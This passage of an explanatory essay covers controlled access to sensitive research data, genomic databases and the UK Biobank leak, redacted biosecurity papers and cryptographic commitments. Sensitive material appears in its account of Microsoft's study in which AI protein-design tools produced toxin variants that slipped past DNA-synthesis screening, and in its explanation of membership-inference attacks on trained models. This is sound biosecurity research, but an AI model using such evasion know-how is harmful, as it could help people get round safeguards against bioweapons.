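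A sceptic who wants to rerun the economist's analysis has to propose a project, obtain sworn status and wait, just as she did, because her data can't be downloaded. The Bureau makes replication easier for researchers who already have access. It requires a technical report detailed enough for other authorised researchers to reproduce the project's benefits, and it keeps the files on its system for two years before archiving them. It will also clear code for publication, although a large amount takes several weeks. Someone with access can sometimes rerun an analysis and certify the result for a journal, so that others don't have to apply for access to check it.

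Agencies can also stop taking applications. According to notices on the SAP Portal in June 2026, the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting new applications and paused its review of existing ones, and the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service had postponed its 2025 application window. Neither notice gave a date for reopening, so a sceptic who needed those records could not apply for access.

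### Sending the code instead of the researcher

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the health records of patients in England without giving them access to the records. A team led by Ben Goldacre, a doctor at the University of Oxford, built it with several partners in 2020 to study COVID-19. Researchers write their analysis on their own computers and test it on dummy data, invented records with the same layout as the real ones. They submit the code, and the system runs it inside the secure data centres that already store the records. Trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before the researchers receive them. An early study in *Nature* used the records of more than 17 million adults to identify who was most likely to die of COVID-19.

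OpenSAFELY relies less on safe people and more on a safe setting, because its users have no records to browse. A sworn researcher at an FSRDC could look up a neighbour's business, and the Bureau counts on the oath, computer logs and the threat of prosecution to prevent it. OpenSAFELY users also have to publish their code, and the system keeps a public log of what it has run, so critics without access to the data can still look for mistakes in the method.

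The drawback is that dummy data lack the quirks of real records. If a clinic's software recorded every missing birth date as 1 January 1900, a researcher who could see the records would soon notice many implausibly old patients, but one who saw only averages might conclude that the clinic's patients were unusually long-lived. Code can also produce a table in which one cell describes a single patient, or two tables that reveal that patient when one is subtracted from the other, so OpenSAFELY still needs people to check its outputs.

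## How do genomic databases control who gets a copy, and has the control held?

OpenSAFELY keeps health records in place, and researchers send their code to where the records are held. Genomic databases have more often let researchers download a copy, after approving them and having their university sign a contract. The best-known American example is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. It holds people's genetic data alongside traits such as blood pressure or a diagnosis. Random codes replace the names, but DNA is distinctive enough that it may still identify someone.

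### Getting a copy

Suppose a cardiologist at an American university wants to look for genetic variants that raise the risk of heart failure. She describes her project in a data access request, and an official authorized to sign for the university signs it with her, so the university is also responsible for what she does.

A data access committee of federal employees then decides whether the project fits what the volunteers agreed to. If they consented only to diabetes research, it should refuse her. It also considers whether the work could lead to discrimination. According to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, NIH's restricted repositories received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023, and the committees approved around 78%.

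The contract, called a Data Use Certification, allows the cardiologist to use the data only for the approved project. She may not pass them on or try to identify anyone, and she must report a security breach within 24 hours of discovering it. She has to reapply every year, and the committee checks her progress report for signs that she has departed from her research plan or given unapproved colleagues access. If she breaks the terms, NIH can suspend her access or demand a plan to correct the violation.

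Unlike the bakery economist, the cardiologist can work on her university's computers with her own software, and nobody at NIH inspects her results before she publishes them. This is far more convenient, but NIH has to trust her and her university with the records.

### How averages gave people away

At first NIH controlled access only to the individual records. Anyone could look up a study's pooled frequencies, which might show that 30% of the patients' gene copies had a particular variant at one position. This seemed safe because pooling hundreds or thousands of patients appeared to hide each person's data.

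Nils Homer and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it wasn't. They were working on a forensic problem, how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. Their test needs the target's own DNA profile, the frequencies in the mixture, and the frequencies in a similar reference population. At each position *j* it computes

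D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Y is the target's frequency at that position (0, ½ or 1, because people have two copies), P is the frequency in the reference population, and M is the frequency in the mixture. D is positive when the target is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. If the target isn't in the mixture, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel. If the average D is too far above zero to be due to chance, the target is probably in the mixture. In laboratory mixtures, the team detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

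The method works because many tiny differences add up. In a study of 1,000 patients, one woman's DNA typically pulls the pooled frequency at each position about 0.03 percentage points towards her own. Chance variation in who else joined the study moves it by about 1 point, so nobody could spot her from one position. But her pull is always towards her own DNA, so its total grows in proportion to the number of positions, while the chance errors go both ways and partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number.

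| Positions compared | Total pull towards her | Typical total chance error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 300 points | 100 points |
| 100,000 | 3,000 points | 320 points |

These figures assume that the positions are independent and the reference frequencies are exact, so a real attacker would need more positions. The attacker would also need the woman's DNA profile. But if everyone in the study had schizophrenia, confirming that she took part would reveal her diagnosis.

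NIH took the pooled results out of public view in August 2008. The threat turned out to be smaller than it first looked. Rosemary Braun and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, found that the test wrongly flagged many more people than its inventors had believed, because it depends on assumptions such as a well-matched reference population. In 2018 NIH reopened most summary results but kept controls on sensitive studies. For ten years, researchers had to apply for figures that NIH later considered mostly safe to publish. The caution was still reasonable, because NIH could reverse it.

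### What NIH knows about misuse

NIH confirmed 40 violations of its genomic data rules between July 2018 and May 2024, according to GAO. Ten were failures to cite the database in a paper, which GAO did not count as a security problem. The other 30 included seven projects that went beyond their approved purpose, seven security breaches such as a compromised server, and three cases in which unapproved people used the data. The committees imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases. They often imposed none when researchers had reported the violation themselves and quickly fixed it.

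NIH learned of thirty violations in almost six years, very few for a system that handles tens of thousands of requests a year. The count is weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because NIH relied on researchers' own reports, whistleblowers and its reviews of renewal and close-out paperwork. A researcher who had sold a copy would be unlikely to disclose it in an annual report. NIH did not audit whether users had encrypted the data or locked the server room unless it already suspected a problem. GAO recommended proactive monitoring. NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be hard because the agency oversees so much genomic research.

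### Tighter rules and their price

NIH had already begun to require better security. Since January 2025, researchers who obtain or renew access have had to attest that their systems meet NIST SP 800-171, the federal cybersecurity standard for controlled unclassified information. NIH also set requirements for people who help build tools and platforms for the data (COGR, 2024).

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) then barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access repositories, effective 4 April 2025. These countries accounted for about 7% of requests in fiscal year 2023, nearly all from China, and the committees approved them at about the same rate as other requests. NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved these countries. The case for the bar therefore rests on what their governments might do with Americans'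 DNA and on NIH's difficulty in vetting applicants there, rather than on past misuse.

In September 2025, NIH (2025) set common standards for how the repositories accept data, approve users and protect their systems. The last of these took effect in February 2026. A draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, which NIH (2025) published in December 2025, would go further by requiring NIH-funded institutions to protect 11 types of human data, including genomes, health records and images of the face or head. Institutions could share these data openly only with the volunteers' explicit consent and a finding of very low risk, or where a law or treaty allowed it. A repository that only asked users to register would not count as controlled. The draft suggests that genomic summary results would typically stay open.

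Such rules can leave researchers without data for months. On 21 October 2025, Wake Forest University's medical research institute announced that it had paused access to dbGaP and NIH's other controlled repositories because its systems did not yet meet the new standard. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), more than 25 internal teams were working through 110 controls with help from outside contractors. The institute hoped to finish in January and committed to finishing by the end of March.

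NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses to the draft policy. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists in poorer institutions cannot readily meet the security standard, which effectively stops them from sharing data. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, supported protecting volunteers but objected that the government had designed the standard for information that might affect national security, not for research data without names. Better security should reduce breaches like the seven compromised systems, but it would not stop an approved user from misusing the data.

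### Models that carry their training data

The University of Pittsburgh lists another new NIH restriction, on using controlled data for generative AI models. Researchers may not freely share a model trained on controlled records, because sharing it might also disclose the records.

Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts its training data well. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise particular records, especially unusual ones. If a model is trained on hospital records that include one 34-year-old beekeeper with a rare blood disease, someone who types in those three facts might get back the rest of the beekeeper's medical history. Even if the model never reproduces a record, an attacker can test whether it predicts a known person's data unusually well, which suggests that the person's data was used in training. This test applies Homer's idea to weights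 instead of frequencies.

An output check doesn't help much here, because an officer can see that a table cell describes one patient, but nobody can read a medical history in a file of a billion numbers. The oversight committee of UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers, also saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' records. It called for a faster review of the risk, though UK Biobank (2026) reports no test of it. The restriction can also hinder scientific criticism, because a critic who wants to test the model itself may first have to get approval for the data.

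### The UK Biobank listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings by about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records on individual volunteers, and one of those three described data on all 500,000.

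UK Biobank had let approved researchers download copies since 2012. In 2024 it moved nearly all new work to an online platform and blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could still export their own results without any check on the output. According to UK Biobank, people altered volunteers' records to pass as results and exported them. In two of the three cases, the person responsible was not an approved user. A postgraduate at one Chinese hospital had used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at another had used a registered researcher's account. The third case was still unexplained in June. The codes in the seller's screenshot came from one hospital's project, but the dataset that hospital obtained from the seller came from another hospital's project.

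The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reported that the data included genome sequences. UK Biobank describes only tables of items such as diagnosis codes, and says researchers could never download whole genomes. It believes nobody bought the data, and it knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their own help. These assurances are weaker than they sound, because the committee relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little chance to verify them.

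An independent expert who advised the committee noted that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed every listing, and that UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip-off. This is good reason to doubt that NIH's short list of violations is complete.

The older copies are harder to deal with. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024, and by June 2026 about 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs. Some researchers also accidentally leaked records when they posted their code on GitHub, a software-sharing site. The Next Web says an investigation in March found dozens of such leaks. The campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Consolidated biobank questions* (2026) that UK Biobank had admitted losing control of its dataset. UK Biobank's report does not say this, but the figures suggest much the same about the downloaded copies.

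On 23 April UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone and emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom had theses or grant deadlines approaching. It was already planning an automated output check before the incident because it estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September, at first with no downloads of results. The reopening was then delayed. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that a security company had approved the platform by 22 October, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a meeting on 16 December to discuss the staged reopening.

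NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from Americans, had a similar gap. Researchers must work on its platform and may not download detailed records. NIH officials told GAO that the platform was monitored continuously. Digital Health Insights reports that government auditors could still start a forbidden download by ticking a box to say they understood the policy. The system could not distinguish harmless results from volunteers' records. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, recommended a control to prevent such downloads and marked the recommendation as implemented in April 2026.

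### What contracts deter and what they cannot undo

Contracts work best on people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. UK Biobank could trace some of the listings from a screenshot because it recognised the codes it had given to particular projects. It then banned whole hospitals, which gives other institutions a reason to watch their own staff. Britain's data protection regulator also began asking whether a third party had committed a crime. But the postgraduate who borrowed a login was not a registered user and had less to lose than the colleague whose name was on the project. Contracts with researchers also don't stop outside hackers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *2.8 million people affected by data breach at Baylor Genetics*, reported a breach of that size at a genetic testing company in September.

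Once a copy is out, the remedies are poor. A genome can't be replaced like a stolen card number, and it also reveals things about the person's relatives. A hospital can't prove that it has deleted every copy. UK Biobank's contract allows audits, and its committee now wants them, but an auditor can only search the places where copies are likely to be. UK Biobank is also refusing to readmit institutions until they confirm deletion, which should work better on those that still want access than on those that have finished with the data.

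The number of copies matters as much as the trustworthiness of the people holding them. Suppose each institution has a 0.1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% with ten institutions and 78% with 1,500. That risk may be tolerable for a health database, because a buyer of leaked data still has to identify people in it before doing most kinds of harm. It is harder to accept for weapon instructions, since a single leaked copy could be enough to cause harm.

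## What happens when a paper is published with the dangerous part removed?

Removing the dangerous part of a paper limits how many copies of that part exist, but someone then has to choose which scientists may have it. Readers also have to decide how much to trust what remains. Biologists have faced both problems in three well-known cases.

| | H5N1 influenza, 2011–12 | Supposed new botulinum toxin, 2013 | AI-designed toxin genes, 2025 |
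|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers or authors wanted to cut | Methods and detailed results | The toxin's genetic sequence | The designs, a record of which ones passed screening, and the code |
| Who could get it | Nobody found a workable answer | The discoverers and laboratories they shared with | Applicants approved by a nonprofit |
| What followed | Both papers appeared in full | Other scientists found that an existing antitoxin worked | The journal published the paper and accepted permanent controls on the rest |

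### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two research groups funded by NIH altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

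The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced this advice on 20 December 2011 but could only ask the journals to follow it, because neither paper was classified. The editors of *Science* replied that their cooperation would depend on a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

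Many scientists needed the missing details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and some of the most important of these laboratories were in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, where the virus was circulating. Officials would have had to decide who could receive the details, who would send them and what would happen if a recipient passed them on. US export controls also generally exempt published research, so details cut from a paper might have needed a licence before anyone could send them abroad.

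The World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers, journal editors and influenza specialists. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough, and that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing censored versions immediately.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier had to get an export licence from the Dutch government before publishing, and his paper appeared in *Science* on 22 June, six months after the announcement that parts of it should be removed.

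The lack of a distribution system was only one reason for the reversal. The board had heard new evidence that the details would help with surveillance. The revised papers also made the danger look smaller. Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, though many people thought it had. For months outsiders had argued about how dangerous the work was without being able to read it. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication.

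No misuse of either paper has come to light. This is weak evidence about whether the board's first decision was right, because the board was worried about a small chance of an enormous disaster. It is clearer that the plan failed in practice. The board took a few weeks to decide what to cut, but the government then could not find a way to share that material with the people who needed it.

### The toxin that already had an antidote

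In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an eighth type of botulinum toxin. They also reported that antitoxins against the seven known types did not neutralise it. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. After consulting government agencies, the authors and editors withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until somebody developed a treatment.

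The case for withholding looked strong because misuse would do more damage if doctors had no antidote, and readers could still learn that the toxin existed and how the team had tested it.

But the claim that there was no antidote was wrong. In late 2014 other researchers published the strain's genome, and the supposedly new toxin proved to be a hybrid of two known types, A and F. In June 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised the hybrid.

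The correction took about 20 months, and the sequence was unavailable to the public for roughly the first 14, so withholding it delayed the correction by at most about 14 months. The real delay was probably shorter, because a sequence can suggest that an antitoxin will work, but only an experiment with the toxin can confirm it. Few laboratories are allowed to handle botulinum toxin, and they would have needed a sample from California even if the journal had published the sequence. Still, specialists could have seen at once from a public sequence that part of the toxin closely resembled type A, which was a good reason to test the type A antitoxin again.

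The rule for withholding a layer uses an estimate of damage, which in this case depended on the claim that most needed checking. If the authors had sent the sequence and a sample to two or three other approved laboratories before publication, those laboratories might have found the mistake without giving the sequence to anyone else.

### AI-designed toxin genes

Scientists usually order DNA from companies that make it to specification. The companies use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI software for designing proteins could get past these checks. The software changes a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence.

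Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. They tested the screening software that DNA companies use, helped its makers improve it and tested it again. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Like Urbina and colleagues' toxic molecules, the designs existed only on computers.

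In initial tests, Jake Beal, whose company makes one of the screening programs, tried 10,000 AI-modified versions of one toxin and found that the program caught almost none of them, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Other programs did better, but Wittmann said in Microsoft Research's podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025) that some programs had flagged barely any of the designs that seemed most likely to work. After the makers updated their software, the programs missed about 3% of those designs on average.

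A design that gets through screening may not work as a toxin. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory to see whether they still worked. They concluded that the design software of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. This was an important check on the original warning that didn't require making a toxin, but it was not fully independent, because three of the *Science* paper's authors, including Horvitz and Wittmann, took part.

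### Publishing the study

Horvitz and Wittmann had planned to present their first results at a workshop in October 2023. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper, The Tech reports. They instead worked in confidence with screening companies, and in about July 2024 they told DNA companies around the world about the weakness and the updated software.

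They then had to decide what to disclose to everyone else. Government officials and biosecurity experts gave them contradictory advice. The Tech says *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the study. In Horvitz's account on the podcast, the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. In both accounts, the journal would not accept the main claims without more detail.

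The solution was controlled access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and an author of the paper, described three kinds of withheld material to Microsoft Research:

- **The designs:** the protein sequences that the software produced.
- **The designs with their screening results:** the same sequences, marked to show which ones the screening software had flagged.
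- **The code:** the complete program for repeating the work.

The authors asked how much each item would add to what someone planning misuse could already get. The design tools were public, so a capable person could produce similar sequences, but a finished list of sequences would save work. The screening results would save more work because they show which designs passed. Somebody with the code could repeat the process with a different protein.

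Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive the material. IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running.

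Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should get access. Someone without an institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

The scheme settles most of the issues that made redaction unworkable in 2012, including who keeps the material, who chooses the recipients and who pays. But there seems to be no public count of applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is quick, fair or strict. There is also no published replication by an approved user unconnected to the authors, which would be the best evidence that the arrangement still allows independent scrutiny.

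IBBIS also has ties to the study whose withheld material it controls. Its technical lead helped to write the paper, and the lead author's employer provided IBBIS's endowment. A critic who suspects that the paper exaggerates the danger therefore has to apply to an organisation with some interest in the paper's reputation. There is no evidence that IBBIS has turned away critics, but letting applicants appeal to somebody outside IBBIS would make the scheme easier to trust.

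Approved users receive copies, so IBBIS has the same problem as a genomic database. Easier approval helps science but makes an eventual leak more likely.

### Was it worth withholding anything after the fix?

Software companies often publish a flaw once they have fixed it, and the makers of the main screening programs had fixed theirs. The case for continued secrecy is that the updated programs still missed some designs, and a list of those would be more useful to someone seeking to cause harm than the original list.

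Flaws in screening programs also tend to be correlated, unlike typical flaws in computer security, as Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. A design that escaped one program might therefore escape another whose makers had not updated it.

Withholding part of a paper does less good when the reader could repeat the study. In Microsoft's history of the project, Beal said it made no sense to put up a door behind someone who was already in the room. The team was willing to give access to people with the tools and skill to replicate the experiment within a few hours.

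Deciding what to publish took far longer than first updating the screening programs. Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the main programs had an update within a week or two, and that the team wrote the paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years working out how to release the information. Some of that time went into inventing a procedure, which the next team may not have to do. During the same period, the team added back a good deal of information it had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. Alexanian said specialists who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology found this paper more convincing because it contained data.

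The same group has used the arrangement again. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated programs. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper describes the method and shows summary charts, but readers must apply to IBBIS for the supplementary data.

The paper also identifies the programs by number instead of name. On one demanding version of the test, their scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A DNA company choosing a program would want to know which one scored lowest, but so would someone planning misuse and that program's competitors. Withholding the names may be sensible, but it protects the program's commercial reputation as well as the public.

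### Controlling the data that models learn from

IBBIS controls material from a finished study. Some researchers want controls to begin earlier, with restrictions on data that could train an AI model to design dangerous viruses. More than 100 scientists endorsed controls of this general kind after a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reviewing the restrictions to refine them.

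*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five biosecurity data levels. Their names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
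| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts or avoid detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, with work in an enclave |
| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Advance screening, with work in an enclave |

At the upper levels, scientists would send their code to where the data is held, as OpenSAFELY users do. They could train a model inside the enclave, but could not take out its weights if it was trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights might reveal that data.

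Two AI models provide evidence that training on viral data improves performance on tasks involving viruses. ESM3, a model of proteins, and Evo 2, a model of genomes, were deliberately trained without certain viral data, and both did worse on such tasks. Some of the developers later fine-tuned Evo 2, meaning they trained it further, on sequences from viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting sequences from other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could evade immunity.

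This supports the idea that viral data give a model viral skills, but Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how large the improvements were. Better sequence prediction also doesn't show that a model can design a dangerous virus. And the study restored the missing skills with existing sequences, while the proposal covers only newly created data. Leaving viral data out of a model's training offers little protection if the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

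The authors ignore old data because trying to remove public data from the internet would probably fail and could harm health research, as Jaime Yassif argues in a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. Most of the data needed for future biological models do not exist yet, so controls on new data could still make a difference.

The levels may also rest on a wrong assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues place the tightest controls on experimental measurements of what viruses do, because they expect a genetic sequence alone to reveal too little. But they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If larger models can also predict the most worrying properties this way, the tightest controls will be on the wrong data.

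### Controlling the models themselves

NTI's own framework covers biological AI tools rather than data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is based on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. It gives each tool one of four risk levels and distinguishes between handing over the whole model and providing access through an application programming interface (API), where users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

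| Risk from the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The API column has looser requirements because the developer can watch for unusual requests and block them, and the user cannot remove the safeguards. The lowest level of checking may require only an institutional email address and a credible affiliation. A user who must have a reason for access might also have to show identification or speak to someone by video, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community. A user who must have a specific project might have to supply funding documents or name a colleague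 who can confirm the plans.

An API would be enough for a biologist who only wants predictions. But if a developer claims that a model cannot design anything dangerous, a sceptic might want to examine its training data or see whether further training changes its behaviour, which an API may not allow. Carter and Butchello accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access, including to the full model.

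### Who is left out, who waits and who pays

Legitimacy checks favour people with familiar employers. A researcher at Oxford can prove an affiliation with an email address, while an equally capable one at a new institute in Malawi may have to explain what the institute is. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about this, especially for scientists in poorer countries. One wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automatic check, which would help unusual applicants but cost more and let the reviewer's prejudices influence the outcome more.

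An API can also make access fairer, because people can use a large model through it without powerful computers or much technical skill. But international users may not trust a platform run by the US government. One interviewee also said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that NIH's data access committees can take months to reach decisions, which are then hard to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines for classifying data and answering requests, and a neutral body to hear appeals. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write clear rules for privately funded scientists as well as government grantees, so nobody could escape them by changing funders.

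Even a short wait can be too long in an epidemic. The authors would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would first have to decide that the outbreak was significant. This may still be unclear in the early days, when scientists most need to share data. A rule that automatically suspended the restrictions after the first confirmed cluster of cases would be faster but would release some data unnecessarily.

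Controlled access also takes staff time and costs money. One of Carter and Butchello's case studies concerns an unnamed international organisation with data and code from a study of DNA screening, a description that fits IBBIS. It had already spent staff time on its access scheme and expected to spend more on checking each user. It might also have to pay legal fees for user agreements and advice on export controls. Microsoft could afford an endowment for one paper, but a university laboratory with a similar finding probably could not.

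Enclaves for training AI models would cost far more because they need large amounts of secure computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared platform and suggest that user fees could support its operation. Carter and Butchello want research funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who control access responsibly. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, is planning tiered access for its own pandemic data and tools, which would spare outside developers the cost of building a separate system. User fees would be the easiest funding to arrange, but they would be hardest to afford for the small, poorly funded laboratories that already have the most trouble proving they are legitimate.

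## Can a result be proved without being shown?

Controlled access lets outsiders check a withheld finding, but each of them could leak it. Cryptography can reduce that risk by letting someone publish evidence about a document or calculation while keeping it secret.

### Committing to a secret document

The simplest tool is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same string or to work back from the string to the file.

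Suppose the university group that found the refund prompts finishes its report in March and posts its hash. In September, after the shops have fixed their assistants, the group publishes the report. Anyone can then hash the report and compare the result with the hash posted in March. If they match, the group had exactly that text in March and did not improve its figures afterwards.

A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true, since the group could have hashed a false report. It could also have posted hashes of ten contradictory predictions and revealed only the one that came true. And the hash is of little use to readers until the group releases the report. For example, a hash of the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December would help outsiders only if the companies later published the methods.

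Short texts need extra care when hashed, because they can be guessed. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who had learned of Anthropic's forthcoming paper on post-quantum cryptography in a briefing, tweeted a hash of its title. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until the hash of one matched (Aaronson 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). An ordinary computer can test a million guesses in about a second. The standard remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal both later. A group committing to a dangerous prompt would need this precaution, because a prompt may be only a sentence long.

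AI companies already use commitments. Anthropic's public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its models includes hash commitments, which can later show what the company knew and when.

### Proving more than possession

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret has a particular property. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without revealing which is which. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

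Modern versions replace this exchange with a file that anyone can check. A zero-knowledge virtual machine is software that proves a public program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Readers can confirm that the program produced 5, but they can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

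### Google's withheld circuits

Google used this kind of software to support a claim about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects bitcoin wallets and much web traffic. A private key is a very large number, *k*. The matching public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times. Recovering *k* from the public key is meant to be infeasible for an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one that large.

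The size of the quantum computer needed depends on the circuit, the sequence of elementary operations it would perform. At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two circuits for breaking 256-bit keys. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive operation whose number largely determines the running time. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits needed were nearly 20 times as high.

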